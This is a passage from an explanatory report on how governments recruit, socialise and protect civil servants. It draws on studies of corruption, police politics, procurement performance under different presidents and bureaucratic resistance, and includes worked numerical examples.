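| 20% | 114 | 106 | Only honest people |
| 40% | 108 | 112 | Only dishonest people |

As older officials retire, the first service becomes cleaner and the second more corrupt, even though both pay the same and recruit from the same population. The tipping point in this example is a third. Above that share, a government would have to reduce the opportunities for bribes, or remove many corrupt officials at once, before honest people would apply.

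A pay rise would have opposite effects in the two services. At a salary of 110, honest and dishonest people would apply to both, so the clean service would start to get dishonest applicants and the corrupt one would start to get honest ones. Barfort and colleagues concluded that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates in Denmark. That conclusion shouldn't be applied to India without further evidence.

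The two studies fit this account but don't prove it. India and Denmark differ in much more than corruption, including how secure and well paid government jobs are compared with private ones. The students also stated only a preference, and many will never get the job they prefer. A stronger test would follow one country's recruits over decades as corruption rose or fell.

### The trouble with testing for motives

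If dedication and honesty matter, an agency could test applicants for them, but people who want the job have a reason to give the answers the agency is looking for. Unlike a good score on an intelligence test, those answers are easy to fake. An applicant can just tick the box that says making a difference matters more to her than her own success.

Suppose 30 of 100 applicants are dedicated. If everyone answers a questionnaire honestly, 24 of the 30 pass, and so do 14 of the other 70 by mistake, so 63 per cent of those who pass are dedicated. Now suppose half of the 56 undedicated applicants who would have failed learn what to say. Another 28 people pass, and the dedicated share falls to 36 per cent, only slightly above the 30 per cent expected from choosing applicants at random.

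To guard against this risk, Dal Bó and colleagues asked applicants to sign an honour code and collected contact details for their previous employers. They also looked for signs of exaggeration in the answers and found none. But nobody had told the applicants whether the questionnaire would affect their chances. If applicants knew that the government hired people for high PSM scores, their answers would probably change.

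Behaviour is harder to fake than opinions. Deserranno used the women's private donations and records of their past volunteering, which had required them to give money or time, and both measures predicted who would stay. Even these measures would become less useful if employers relied on them openly, because ambitious applicants would start to volunteer. The dice task would fail even faster, since an applicant who knew its purpose would report an ordinary total.

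Some useful traits may also be impossible to test for. In Zambia, the best combination of measured traits explained only 44 per cent of the difference in visits between the two groups of recruits. The posters attracted people who differed in ways that Ashraf and colleagues could not observe, so a panel could not have selected for those differences directly.

A modest salary can help with some of this sorting, because accepting lower pay costs an applicant money, while ticking a box costs her nothing. It will put off an able person who is only pretending to care, but not someone who doesn't care about the work and has no better offer, like the first group of possible caseworkers, who apply at either salary.

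## How agencies change the people who join them

A welfare office can hire a caseworker for what she cares about, but years of training and of working with colleagues and claimants may then change her values, a process researchers call socialisation. An agency that could steer this process would depend less on attracting the right applicants.

### The forest rangers

In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Herbert Kaufman described an agency that seemed to manage this. He studied five US Forest Service rangers across the country. They worked far from their superiors and dealt constantly with local interests, such as firms that wanted to exploit the forests. The Service could easily have lost control of its rangers but stayed strongly unified, according to the notes for *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book.

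The Service relied partly on supervision. It settled many questions in advance through rules, budgets and work plans, and looked for rangers who departed from them. Rangers filed reports and kept official diaries, inspectors visited, and members of the public could appeal a ranger's decision.

The Forest Service also chose men who fitted in, trained them after they joined, and encouraged them to identify with the agency. Kaufman reasoned that a ranger needs both the will and the ability to carry out his superiors' decisions. A willing ranger who lacks the skill will carry them out badly, and a skilled one who strongly opposes them can do as much damage.

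Transfers helped the Forest Service both monitor rangers and build their loyalty. A ranger who takes over a district can see what his predecessor did there, and Kaufman listed transfers among the ways of detecting deviation. A ranger who keeps moving also has less time to grow attached to local timber firms and more reason to treat the Service as his community.

Kaufman called the result "voluntary conformity", but he credited both kinds of control. Every ranger experienced both, so his study can't show how much each contributed. It also can't separate the effects of socialisation from those of recruitment. About nine in ten rangers were white men trained as foresters, and many had probably absorbed the profession's outlook before they joined.

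In *Let's Look Again*, a later reply to a critic, Kaufman recalled warning that so much compliance and consensus might leave the Forest Service unable to adapt when its political surroundings changed. He thought events had justified the warning. Environmental laws and public involvement had opened up the fairly closed system of the 1950s, as Tipple and Wellman (1991) describe in *Herbert Kaufman's Forest Ranger Thirty Years Later*.

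### What recruits bring with them

Researchers have to question recruits when they arrive and again later to find out how much an agency changes them. For *Becoming Bureaucrats* (2014), the political scientist Zachary Oberfield followed police officers and welfare caseworkers from their first day to the end of their second year. Their views and motives changed somewhat, but stayed closely tied to those they had expressed at the start. Oberfield concluded that what officials become depends heavily on who applies and whom the agency hires.

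In part of the project, reported in *Rule Following and Discretion at Government's Frontlines*, Oberfield (2010) examined how far recruits came to see themselves as rule followers. That self-image matters for compliance because a caseworker alone with a claimant decides how strictly to apply the rules.

Oberfield later followed a group of new police officers for ten years. He found little sign that the department had radically changed them, or that officers who fitted in badly were much more likely to leave. The police socialise recruits more intensively than most agencies do, so he thought selection might matter more than socialisation elsewhere too.

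Early attitudes can predict later ones very well even if the job changes everyone. Suppose five recruits rate their trust in the public at 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of ten, and two years later at 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Their first ratings predict the second ones perfectly, yet each recruit has lost a point. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether the job caused the fall, because people who never joined may have lost a point too as they got older.

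### Joining the police

The best comparison group is people who wanted the job but didn't get it. Goncalves and Tuttle (2024), in *Police Work and Political Identity*, used civil-service exams to find such people and asked whether police work changes officers' politics.

In Florida, would-be police officers take a certification exam after about 770 hours of training. Goncalves and Tuttle linked the results of 14,491 people who took the exam between 2013 and 2019 to police employment records, voter registrations and campaign donations. They compared people who passed at the first attempt with people who failed in the same year. Before the exam, 41 per cent of those who passed were Republicans, compared with 28 per cent of those who failed, but the two groups had been following parallel trends.

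After it, passing raised Republican registration by 1.6 percentage points. This understates the effect of the job, because some people who failed tried again and some who passed never joined. Passing made people only about 30 points more likely to work as police officers. If it affected their politics only through the job, the effect of becoming an officer is

1.6 / 0.298 ≈ 5.4 percentage points

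Passing raised Republican registration by 4.6 points among people who hadn't been Republicans, but made no clear difference among those already registered with the party. The results for these two groups average about 2.6 points rather than 1.6, so dividing people by their earlier party may overstate the change. White and Hispanic applicants shifted, but Black applicants didn't. Men and women shifted by similar amounts, as did applicants over and under 30.

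Becoming an officer also raised turnout in general elections by about 12.6 points. Passing the exam made people half a point more likely to donate to Republican campaigns, but no more likely to donate to Democratic ones.

Goncalves and Tuttle had exact exam scores for Columbus, Ohio, so they could compare people just above and just below the pass mark, who should be nearly identical. Those just above were 4.6 percentage points more likely to join the city's police and 4.3 points more likely to vote later in a Republican primary. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the job turned nearly every extra recruit into a Republican primary voter, which isn't believable. The payroll records start ten years after the exam records, so they miss some recruits, and the voting estimate is imprecise. Columbus therefore supports the direction of the Florida result but not its size. Reassuringly,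 the change in voting appeared only in years when narrowly passing made a real difference to someone's chance of being hired.

Goncalves and Tuttle also examined which part of the experience changes people. The training academy doesn't seem to cause the change, because people who qualified for training but later failed the certification exam didn't become more Republican. Higher income doesn't explain it either, since those who passed moved to somewhat poorer neighbourhoods. But people who joined agencies with more Republican officers shifted further, and Goncalves and Tuttle attribute about 30 per cent of the change among non-Republicans to their colleagues.

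Colleagues can't be the whole explanation, though, because firefighters also lean Republican and joining a fire department had no clear effect on party registration. The work itself is therefore a likely cause. In a survey of 499 Philadelphia officers in 2000, about half agreed that seeing misery and cruelty every day gives police a different view of human nature.

### How much is selection?

The Florida study measures selection and socialisation on the same scale. In 2020, 46.9 per cent of the officers in the sample were Republicans, compared with 33.2 per cent of all registered voters. Socialisation on the job accounts for 5.4 points of this 13.7-point gap, or about 40 per cent, and selection accounts for the rest.

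This split is rough. Ordinary sampling error in the estimate for passing the exam could put the job's share under 10 per cent or over 70. The calculation also assumes that officers who got in because they passed first time respond to the job like everyone else.

Other research also supports the selection half. *Late-adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (2025) uses 44 years of surveys covering over 13 million American students. Those who planned to join the police were already politically further to the right than other students, before they could have done any police work.

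These results are compatible with Oberfield's, though they seem to conflict. If the job moves about 5 officers in 100 to a different party, we can still predict how most of the 100 will be registered later from how they were registered when they applied. Oberfield would be right to say that the department hadn't remade them. But five changes in the same direction can account for a good part of the difference between the police and the public.

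Even a partial effect of this kind complicates hiring. Goncalves and Tuttle added it to Prendergast's model, in which a police department may prefer officers who are hostile to suspects because those officers investigate more carefully. Suppose an applicant values the job at 4 now but would value it at 10 once it had hardened her. She doesn't foresee the change, so the department has to pay her 6 more than if she did. A sympathetic applicant overestimates how much she will enjoy helping suspects, so she accepts lower pay. If the job changes people enough, the department does better to recruit the sympathetic applicant and correct missed arrests by acting on victims' complaints. Guilty suspects then gain less from a careless investigation, so a sympathetic officer has more reason to investigate properly.

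### A lecture on empathy

Police work changes people without anyone planning it. In *Altruism in Governance*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024) tested whether a government can change its officials on purpose, working with the academy that trains Pakistan's senior civil servants. In an earlier survey there, 70 per cent of trainees had said they joined for the perks and power rather than to serve the public.

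The experiment covered all 213 people who entered the service in one year. Mehmood and colleagues call them junior deputy ministers, but they are career officials who got in by examination. Each watched one of four randomly assigned recorded lectures, wrote about it, and discussed it online two weeks later. The first lecture argued that empathy would help them in their careers, and the second that people can become more empathetic. The third made both arguments, and the fourth was about macroeconomics and served as the comparison.

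The career lecture, which lasted about 18 minutes, had surprisingly large effects. Officials who had watched it gave away at least 0.4 standard deviations more in games designed to measure altruism, though they weren't playing for real money. Two months later, a blood bank phoned all the officials to ask for donations. Those who had watched the lecture were twice as likely to agree, but only when the caller requested their exact blood type. After four to six months, they were also more likely to choose visiting an orphanage or volunteering in a poor school over attending a lecture by a senior official. Their marks rose for teamwork but not for quantitative methods.

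The combined lecture had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. It took about as long and also told officials that empathy would help their careers. Mehmood and colleagues offer an explanation based on Bénabou and Tirole's idea that people do good partly to show what they are like. If anyone can learn empathy, a kind act reveals less about a person's character, so the career message may have cancelled the effect of the first message. Chance is a simpler possible explanation, since each group had only 53 or 54 people and, for some outcomes, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. Repeating the experiment with the next year's recruits would help settle the question.

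An earlier version, *Training Effective Altruism*, also claimed that the training affected officials' policymaking a year later. The abstract of the 2024 version doesn't mention this effect, so it is safer not to rely on it.

It is also unclear whether these officials came to care more about other people. They had been taught in the lecture that empathy is rewarded, and the academy kept records of who visited the orphanage, so an ambitious official with no interest in orphans might still have gone. Ambition explains the blood donations less well, because a blood bank made that request by phone. But a lecture that persuades people that kindness will be rewarded gives them an incentive more than it changes their values, and the effect may fade if the promotions don't follow.

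### How motives spread between colleagues

In *Markets Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) modelled motives that pass from one worker to another, whereas their earlier model treated motives as fixed. Motivated workers always make an effort, while selfish workers do so only for a bonus that covers the cost of effort, *c*.

Each firm employs two workers and produces something worth π only if both make an effort. It can't tell the types apart, so it offers everyone the same contract. If a share μ of workers is motivated, a firm that pays a flat wage gets two motivated workers with probability μ². A firm that pays two bonuses always gets the output. Bonuses are therefore worthwhile when

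π × (1 − μ²) ≥ 2*c*

With *c* = 1 and half the workers motivated, this holds for any firm whose output is worth at least 2.7. If 80 per cent are motivated, the output must be worth more than 5.6, so bonuses become rarer as more workers are motivated.

Motivated workers dislike bonuses, which they take as a sign of distrust. Suppose a motivated worker gains 2 from her work under flat pay but loses 1 under a bonus. A selfish worker gains nothing either way, because the bonus only just covers his effort. If more than two-thirds of firms pay bonuses, motivated workers are worse off on average than selfish ones.

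Workers tend to copy whichever type is better off. If 100 people, 60 of them motivated, are paired at random, on average 36 will be in pairs where both are motivated, 16 in pairs where neither is, and 48 in mixed pairs. If each person in a mixed pair has a 60 per cent chance of being motivated after working together, the number of motivated people rises from 60 to about 65, while a 40 per cent chance would reduce it to about 55.

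A rise or fall in motivation reinforces itself. As motivation spreads, fewer firms pay bonuses, which makes motivation more attractive. In the long run, either everyone in the model is motivated or nobody is, depending on which side of a tipping point the economy starts on.

This is pure theory, and it describes an economy of firms rather than a government agency. An agency also keeps hiring, which prevents the all-or-nothing result. Suppose selfishness wins 60 to 40 in mixed pairs, and each year a tenth of the staff leave and recruits replace them. If half the recruits are motivated, the motivated share of the whole staff settles at about 21 per cent. In this example, raising the share among recruits to 80 per cent lifts the share among staff to only 38 per cent, because working in the agency undoes much of the benefit of better recruitment.

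### What new officials learn from old ones

In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers change each other regardless of what their employer wants. Police training offers good evidence that real workers do too. After the academy, a new Dallas officer spends about six months on patrol with experienced officers who train him. The department assigns the first trainer according to staffing needs, so the match is close to random.

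In *The Effect of Field Training Officers on Police Use of Force*, Adger, Ross and Sloan (2023) measured how often each trainer had used force before meeting the recruit, allowing for the kinds of calls the trainer had answered. The standard deviation among trainers was 138 per cent of the average. Recruits whose first trainer was one standard deviation more forceful used force 12 per cent more often after training. The difference lasted up to two and a half years.

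These recruits also made more minor arrests, but not more arrests for serious crimes. Adger and colleagues think the recruits learned to use force more readily on the same kind of call. Whether a city wants its officers to use more force or less, it has little reason to want the amount to depend on which trainers were available.

Trainers may also pass on other habits. Adger and colleagues cite a Dallas study by Getty and others in which 26.5 per cent of the variation in complaints against recruits was related to their trainers. CNA's *Field Training Programs in Law Enforcement* describes a common saying among officers that trainees should forget what they have just been taught. Trainers show recruits which of the department's academy lessons officers actually follow.

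Adger and colleagues suggest that choosing gentler trainers could have lasting effects, because recruits later become trainers themselves. But going by their own figures, one trainer's influence seems to fade quickly. If a trainer who is 138 per cent above average produces a recruit who is 12 per cent above, and that recruit passes on the same fraction, the next recruit will be only about 1 per cent above. A habit that most trainers share is less likely to fade, because every newcomer learns it from several people and then sees it all around him.

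A newcomer to a welfare office who cares a lot about fitting in with her colleagues (a strong solidary preference) will pick up their habits, whether or not the legislature wants those habits. Her supervisor can choose who trains her, but he needs to know which caseworkers do proper checks when nobody is looking. If he can review only ten files a week, it might be best to take most of them from the two or three people who train everyone else.

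## How officials' political views affect their work

Someone who joins a welfare office at 25 may work for half a dozen governments before she retires, and she will probably disagree with some of them. Rules stop ministers from dismissing her, so she keeps her job when the government changes. To find out whether she then works differently, researchers first have to know her politics.

### Measuring officials' politics

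In the United States, the broadest source of data on officials' politics is the voter file. Most states record the party a voter registers with, and researchers can match these records to lists of government employees by name, age and place. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, did this for almost two million people who worked for the federal government between 1997 and 2019, about two-thirds of the employees whose names they had. Some of the others had never registered to vote or had names that fitted several voters. Matched employees had served almost four years longer on average than unmatched ones, so people who left quickly are under-represented.

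In the fifteen states that don't record party, the company that sells the files guesses it from sources such as primary voting and consumer data, and claims to be right at least 85 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong and the parties are equally large, a real difference of 10 points between Democrats and Republicans will look like 7. Only about a quarter of the employees came from these states, and the study's main results barely change when those employees are left out.

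Party registration also doesn't show which issues an official cares about, or how much. A Democrat at the Department of Agriculture may feel strongly about abortion but have no objection to the Republican farm policy she administers.

Campaign donations are a better sign of commitment because they cost money. But most people never donate, and an official who worries about her career may not want to appear on a public list of donors. Researchers can use surveys to ask about particular policies, though officials can answer less than candidly or decline to reply, and the samples are usually small. In an earlier version of *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021) cite a survey of 821 senior federal executives in which those who opposed Donald Trump were more likely to leave after the 2016 election.

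### Who leaves when the president changes

The Democratic share of political appointees was about 80 per cent under Presidents Clinton and Obama and about 30 per cent under Presidents Bush and Trump. But appointees held only about one in 400 federal jobs.

Spenkuch and colleagues found that a change in the president's party moved the Democratic share of career staff by only about 0.2 percentage points. Career staff who shared the president's party weren't noticeably better paid, and those who didn't were no more likely to be transferred out of Washington. The exceptions were near the top, where new career executives were somewhat more likely to belong to the president's party, and more senior executives than usual left in the last months of Obama's presidency.

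Every president therefore inherits many career staff from the other party. According to the 2021 version, about half of the career staff were Democrats throughout the period, while the Republican share fell from 32 to 26 per cent. The Education and State Departments and the EPA had the most Democrats, and the parties were nearly equal at Agriculture and Transportation. Wirsching (2026) reports in *The Limits of Merit* that American police departments are more Republican than the populations they serve, so a Democratic mayor is likely to have many Republicans among her police.

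### The same officer under two presidents

To see whether disagreement affects performance, Spenkuch and colleagues studied procurement officers because they do similar work with a measurable result. These officers select suppliers and then oversee the contracts. The sample covers about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction that 15,187 officers handled between 2004 and 2019.

Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer's own performance under different presidents, because a simple comparison of Democratic and Republican officers would mislead if, for example, Democrats tended to work in agencies with difficult contracts. Suppose that after Obama succeeds Bush, average cost overruns fall from 19 to 18 per cent for Democratic officers and rise from 18 to 19 per cent for Republican ones. Both groups have lived through the same recession and budgets, so those can't easily explain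 why their overruns moved in opposite directions. In this example, each group's overruns are 1 percentage point lower when it shares the president's party.

The table gives the real estimates. An overrun is the extra cost as a share of the initial price, and a delay is the extra time as a share of the planned duration.

| Contracts | Average | Change when the officer shares the president's party, in percentage points |
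|---|---|---|
| Overruns, all contracts | 18.6% | −1.1 |
| Overruns, contracts under 25,000 dollars | 11.6% | −0.4 (could be zero) |
| Overruns, contracts of 25,000 dollars or more | 28.2% | −1.8 |
| Delays, all contracts | 42.4% | −0.1 (could be zero) |
| Delays, contracts planned to last 148 days or more | 39.7% | −1.7 |

On average, a contract for 100,000 dollars ends up costing about 128,200 dollars, and about 1,800 dollars less if the officer and the president belong to the same party. A contract planned to last 200 days finishes three or four days sooner if they share a party. These effects are small, but they are averages over a great many contracts. They were about the same size around the change from Bush to Obama as around the change from Obama to Trump, so they don't seem to reflect a dislike of one particular president.

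The published overrun estimate is about 6 per cent of the average overrun, compared with 8 per cent in the 2021 version, which covered about 7,200 officers. Both versions report an effect of about 1 per cent of the contract's initial value, so the difference seems to come from the average overrun, which was higher in the published version's larger sample.

In the shirking condition, *p* × *L* + *m* ≥ *c*, a change of president should mainly affect *m*, the value the officer puts on doing the job. Spenkuch and colleagues checked whether the other terms changed too. Officers who shared the president's party didn't get fewer contracts, or smaller, shorter or more predictable ones. Officers with larger overruns were no less likely to be promoted, whoever was president. The call-centre experiment changed the chance of detection, and the Dallas study used changes in the cost of effort. This study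 adds a third kind of evidence, because the same person's motives change while her pay and workload stay about the same.

The size of the effect may not carry over to other officials. The sample leaves out the Defense Department, which awards about a third of such contracts. It also ends in 2019, so it covers much of Trump's first term but none of his second. Procurement is also a fairly apolitical job. A Democrat and a Republican probably want much the same from a roof repair contract, but may want very different things from an environmental inspection.

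### Lower morale or sabotage

The officers may have cared less about their work under a president they opposed, or some may have deliberately let costs rise. Spenkuch and colleagues favour the first explanation, largely because of a government survey of federal employees that collected about 5.6 million responses between 2006 and 2020.

The survey is anonymous and doesn't ask about party, so Spenkuch and colleagues estimated each respondent's chance of being a Democrat from sex, minority status and department. In their personnel data, Democrats made up 56 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men in the civil service, and 73 per cent of minority staff and 40 per cent of others. When a Democrat was president, the groups with more Democrats became more likely to say that their work was important, that they were willing to put in extra effort, and that they identified with their organisation's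 mission.

This evidence is indirect. Women and minority employees might feel better about work under a Democratic president because of how their agencies treat them, whatever their own party. The same groups also reported trusting their supervisors more and getting more useful feedback from them, so some of the change may come from better supervision rather than the president's policies.

The contract results are reasonably consistent with lower morale. The effect was largest on large, unpredictable contracts, where an officer's attention matters most, and misaligned officers were no more likely to have their contracts terminated. An overrun on a cleaning contract would also do little to obstruct a president's agenda.

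But an average increase of 1.1 points doesn't rule out a few saboteurs. Every misaligned officer could be slightly less careful, or one in fifty could be letting costs run over by another 55 points. Spenkuch and colleagues also capped the most extreme overruns, which is a sensible way to deal with data errors but would hide part of the damage from a few sabotaged contracts.

We also can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from lost enthusiasm. When one group of officers loses a president it likes, the other gains one, so some of the gap may come from officers in the second group working harder than usual.

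Besley and Ghatak predicted that effort would fall when the mission changed. In the invented example, where the official cared only about the old mission, effort fell by two-thirds. The procurement officers' overruns changed much less, presumably because most of what they value about the job, such as getting a fair price, doesn't depend on who is president.

### Career staff under Reagan

Contract records show what officials did but not how they thought about it. For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?*, Golden (2000) interviewed senior career staff in four agencies whose direction President Reagan wanted to change: the EPA, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Food and Nutrition Service, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

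Golden's book opens with the conflict at the EPA, where Reagan's administrator was trying to slow regulation. Many scholars and presidents had expected career staff to resist in such conflicts. Golden found both cooperation and resistance. *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents* (Wirsching 2023) cites her book as evidence that federal staff are more responsive than resistant to a new administration.

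Golden explains career officials' behaviour by how the appointees managed them, how the officials saw their own role, their professional norms, and the agency they worked in. A career official who thinks her role is to advise and then carry out the decision can disagree with a policy and still work on it. Professional norms can encourage argument as well as obedience. Golden's chapter on the Civil Rights Division is called "Lawyers Who Love to Argue", and a lawyer who argues with her superior in a meeting may well still draft what he asked for.

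The chapter on the Food and Nutrition Service is called "Limited Opportunity, Limited Resistance". If officials cooperate because they have few chances to do anything else, their cooperation is weak evidence of a sense of duty.

Reagan had also given his appointees unusual control. His administration chose them for their agreement with him, and at the Civil Rights Division it checked candidates' résumés for membership of conservative organisations. It also placed appointees well below the top of each agency. Presidents could make more than 2,300 of these lower-level appointments. Golden notes that such appointees could watch the career staff more closely and take over sensitive work themselves. The White House budget office also tightly controlled agencies' money. Some of the cooperation may therefore have come from monitoring, which an interviewer would find hardest to separate from a norm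 of loyal service.

Interviews have other limits. Golden spoke to people who agreed to take part, and the angriest may already have left. Those who stayed had reasons to describe themselves as dutiful professionals or, perhaps, to exaggerate their resistance to a sympathetic listener. Interviews also can't reveal small changes in effort. A procurement officer whose overruns rise from 18 to 19 per cent probably won't notice, let alone tell an interviewer. Officials could have cooperated as Golden describes while working slightly less well, as the contract data suggest.

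### Different officials, similar cases

It is easier to see how much a decision depends on the official when several officials decide similar cases. American immigration judges, who work for the Justice Department, decide whether to grant asylum to people who fear persecution abroad. Judges in the same court often grant it at very different rates. Where the court assigns cases at random, these differences can't simply be due to some judges getting stronger cases.

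Suppose two judges in one court each decide 200 randomly assigned claims, and one grants 60 per cent of them while the other grants 30 per cent. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 10 points. If the judges had exchanged cases, at least 30 applicants in every 100 would have had a different result. The number could be higher, because the stricter judge might grant some claims that the more generous one would refuse. The legislature passed one law, so at least one of them is often not applying it as intended, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

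Random assignment also can't show that ideology is why one judge is stricter than another. The stricter judge may be conservative, but he may also have spent ten years as a prosecutor, know less about the applicants' countries, or have too little time to hear weak witnesses properly. Judges' views aren't randomly assigned, so a link between party and grant rates could reflect their earlier careers. To test for ideology, a researcher would need to know the judges' views and compare judges who are alike in these other ways. Random assignment also makes cases comparable only within a court, since a judge at a detention centre sees different applicants from a judge in a big city.

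Evidence from police officers suggests that party may not explain such gaps. *Political diversity in U.S. police agencies* (2025) compared how officers of different parties enforce the law. Republicans favour more punitive policies, yet among white officers in Chicago, Democrats made more arrests for violent crime. Party often made no detectable difference to enforcement. Officers' politics may still matter, since a small effect can be hard to detect, but the results suggest that training, colleagues and the call itself often matter more.

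### Withholding effort to influence elections

Officials can also use their work to put pressure on the politicians who control them. In June 2020, after the murder of George Floyd and weeks of protest, New York's city council voted 32 to 17 for a budget that it said would cut about a billion dollars from the police. The official cut was 415 million dollars, mostly from overtime. The police unions condemned the budget.

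Wirsching used more than nine million emergency calls to test whether the police then responded more slowly in the districts of councillors who had voted for the cut. Many police precincts cover parts of several council districts, so she could compare districts served by the same precinct. A loss of officers should have slowed a precinct's responses in all of those districts, not only in the ones whose councillors had voted for the cut. She also used ambulances as a check, because traffic would delay them too but their crews had no grievance against the council.

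Relative to ambulances, the police became about 90 seconds slower in the districts that had supported the cut than in those that had opposed it. The average response took 13.4 minutes. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three minutes. The regression implies that about 40 seconds of it came from the police slowing down and about 50 from ambulances becoming quicker in the same districts, possibly by chance. But a comparison of police calls near the boundaries between supporting and opposing districts still found a slowdown of 68 seconds.

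Most of the delay came from calls that already took a long time, such as disputes and traffic accidents, where officers have more discretion. The slowest 5 per cent of calls became almost 7 minutes slower. Wirsching found no fall in the number of incidents that officers in these districts initiated themselves, which should also have fallen if they had simply lost motivation. In a 2022 version of the study, the delays were concentrated in the districts of councillors who could stand again under term limits. That fits an attempt to influence elections better than it fits general resentment.

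The evidence has two important weaknesses. First, the gap between districts seems to have started growing in June, before the vote. This may be because officers already knew how councillors would vote, or because the protests affected these districts differently. Second, it is unclear who made the decision. Precinct commanders may have sent fewer cars to some streets, in which case ordinary officers were following orders. Wirsching says the results are not evidence of a "deep state" that works against elected governments. She expects such pressure mainly from local staff with strong unions and secure jobs, whose work voters can see.

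In *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, Heo and Wirsching use a formal model to show that such a slowdown can work even when voters suspect it. A voter who sees poor service can't tell whether the reform was bad or officials resisted it.

Suppose that when officials do their jobs, service is good 80 per cent of the time under a good reform and 30 per cent under a bad one. When they resist, service is always poor. The voter re-elects the reformer if she thinks the reform is more likely to be good than bad. The table shows how seeing poor service changes her view of the reform.

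| Her confidence in the reform beforehand | After poor service, if she is sure officials didn't resist | After poor service, if she thinks there was a 50% chance that they did |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 26% | 46% |
| 70% | 40% | 62% |

The first voter makes allowances for resistance but still turns against the reformer, so resistance works. The second voter blames the officials and keeps the reformer, even though she would have voted him out if she had trusted them. Heo and Wirsching conclude that officials are most likely to resist when voters are undecided. When a reform is popular, politicians may even push through bad versions of it, because they can blame officials if it fails.

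San Francisco's police seem to have tried something similar with Chesa Boudin, a progressive district attorney whose policies they opposed. Boudin said that body-camera footage showed officers telling victims that they could do nothing and reminding them to vote in his recall election. Voters removed him, and Heo and Wirsching cite research showing that the police then made more stops and arrests. Officers may have been holding back while he was in office, but a new district attorney more willing to prosecute would also have given them more reason to make arrests.

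### When resistance is justified

New York's slowdown, if it was deliberate, is hard to defend. The council had the authority to set the budget, and people who called for help suffered because of a dispute they had no part in. Finer would have recognised it as what happens when officials answer mainly to themselves and their colleagues. If an elected government can't rely on its staff, it can't keep its promises, and voters can't fairly judge it on the results.

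But elected politicians also have to obey the law. The American president has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are "faithfully executed", which makes him an agent as well as a principal. Under President Nixon, the White House gave its appointees a manual on getting round the civil-service rules. One tactic in it, Spenkuch and colleagues recount, was to tell a career executive, without witnesses, that he was no longer wanted. An official who did everything such a superior asked would have been compliant in this report's sense while helping the superior evade the law.

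An official who is ready to refuse unlawful orders will sometimes refuse lawful ones by mistake. If 10 of every 1,000 orders are unlawful, and she recognises nine of them but wrongly objects to 5 per cent of the lawful ones, she will refuse about 59 orders, of which about 50 are lawful. Her readiness to refuse may still be worthwhile if the unlawful orders would do great harm and her mistakes only cause short delays. It is much harder to justify if each mistake permanently blocks a policy that people voted for.

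How she resists therefore matters. If she objects openly and asks for a legal opinion, someone else can correct her, and most of her 50 mistakes will do little harm, but nobody can correct her if she quietly loses the file. Secret resistance also causes the problem in Heo and Wirsching's model, because voters can no longer tell a bad policy from one that officials spoiled. In the Brazilian survey, officials answering a hypothetical question were much more willing to object to a harmful policy than to undermine it in secret.

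A government can ignore an official's open objection or give the task to someone more willing. Resigning keeps the official's conscience clear but may make it easier to bring in a more willing replacement. One senior American diplomat left his post in 2017 over Trump's decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement, yet publicly urged his colleagues to stay and improve things from within. Leaking can alert a court or a legislature to an unlawful order, but it can also be used to defeat a lawful policy that the leaker dislikes. During Trump's first term, EPA staff reportedly leaked confidential information and refused to carry out instructions. A health department spokesman accused government scientists of "sedition" after they had disagreed with the administration about public messages on COVID-19. Disagreeing with a superior about the evidence is part of a scientist's job, and calling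 it sedition makes it harder to notice when officials do obstruct a policy.

Performance research can't measure how often resistance prevents something unlawful, because it doesn't separate good reasons for delay from bad ones. In the procurement data, an officer who held up an improper contract would look the same as one who had stopped caring.

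## Merit hiring and protected careers

An official who refuses an unlawful order needs some protection from the minister who gave it. Many governments provide this through career insulation, meaning rules that keep politicians from deciding officials' hiring, promotion and dismissal. These rules also protect officials who deliberately lose files or do very little work.

Reformers often bundle hiring by examination, protection from dismissal, and promotion by fellow officials. A government can adopt any of these without the others, and they work in different ways.

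### Refusing a favour

Suppose a minister wants our caseworker to approve a benefit for a party donor's cousin who doesn't qualify. Let *m* be the value she puts on doing the job properly, *F* the penalty she expects from auditors or courts if she grants the favour, and *R* the penalty she expects from the minister if she doesn't. She refuses if

*m* + *F* ≥ *R*

Hiring by examination can raise *m*, although exams test knowledge better than character. More reliably, it means that the official doesn't owe her job to the minister's party. It also gives the minister less reason to dismiss her, because he can't promise her job to a supporter. Protection from dismissal lowers *R* directly, whatever she cares about.

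In an invented example, *F* is 3, and *R* is 6 without protection and 1 with it. The caseworker also has to decide whether to make a check that takes 3 units of effort. She expects a penalty of 2.5 for skipping it if her supervisor can easily dismiss her, and 0.5 if he can't.

| Official | Improper favour | Unwatched check |
|---|---|---|
| Cares little (*m* = 1), easy to dismiss | Grants it | Makes it |
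| Cares little, protected | Refuses | Skips it |
| Cares a lot (*m* = 5), easy to dismiss | Refuses | Makes it |
| Cares a lot, protected | Refuses | Makes it |

Protecting officials' careers prevents the favour without making anyone more honest, but the office gets less work done. Hiring better recruits prevents it without losing work, but a minister who could raise *R* to 9 would get the favour even from the dedicated official, unless that official's career was protected.

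### Separate careers

A protected official may still want promotion. If the minister decides who gets it, he can reward her for doing the favour instead of punishing her for refusing. She has more reason to impress senior career officials if they make the decision.

Many corrupt deals need both a politician to arrange them and an official to process them. If both will lose their jobs when their party loses the next election, each has a reason to cover for the other. The separation-of-careers argument is that either can expose the other at less risk when the official's career depends on other officials and the politician's depends on voters.

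Suppose a minister would gain 10 by steering a contract to a friend and lose 50 if exposed. With an official from his own party, he thinks the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, so his expected loss is 2.5 and he goes ahead. With a career official, he thinks the chance is 30 per cent, so his expected loss is 15 and he doesn't, even if nobody involved is more honest.

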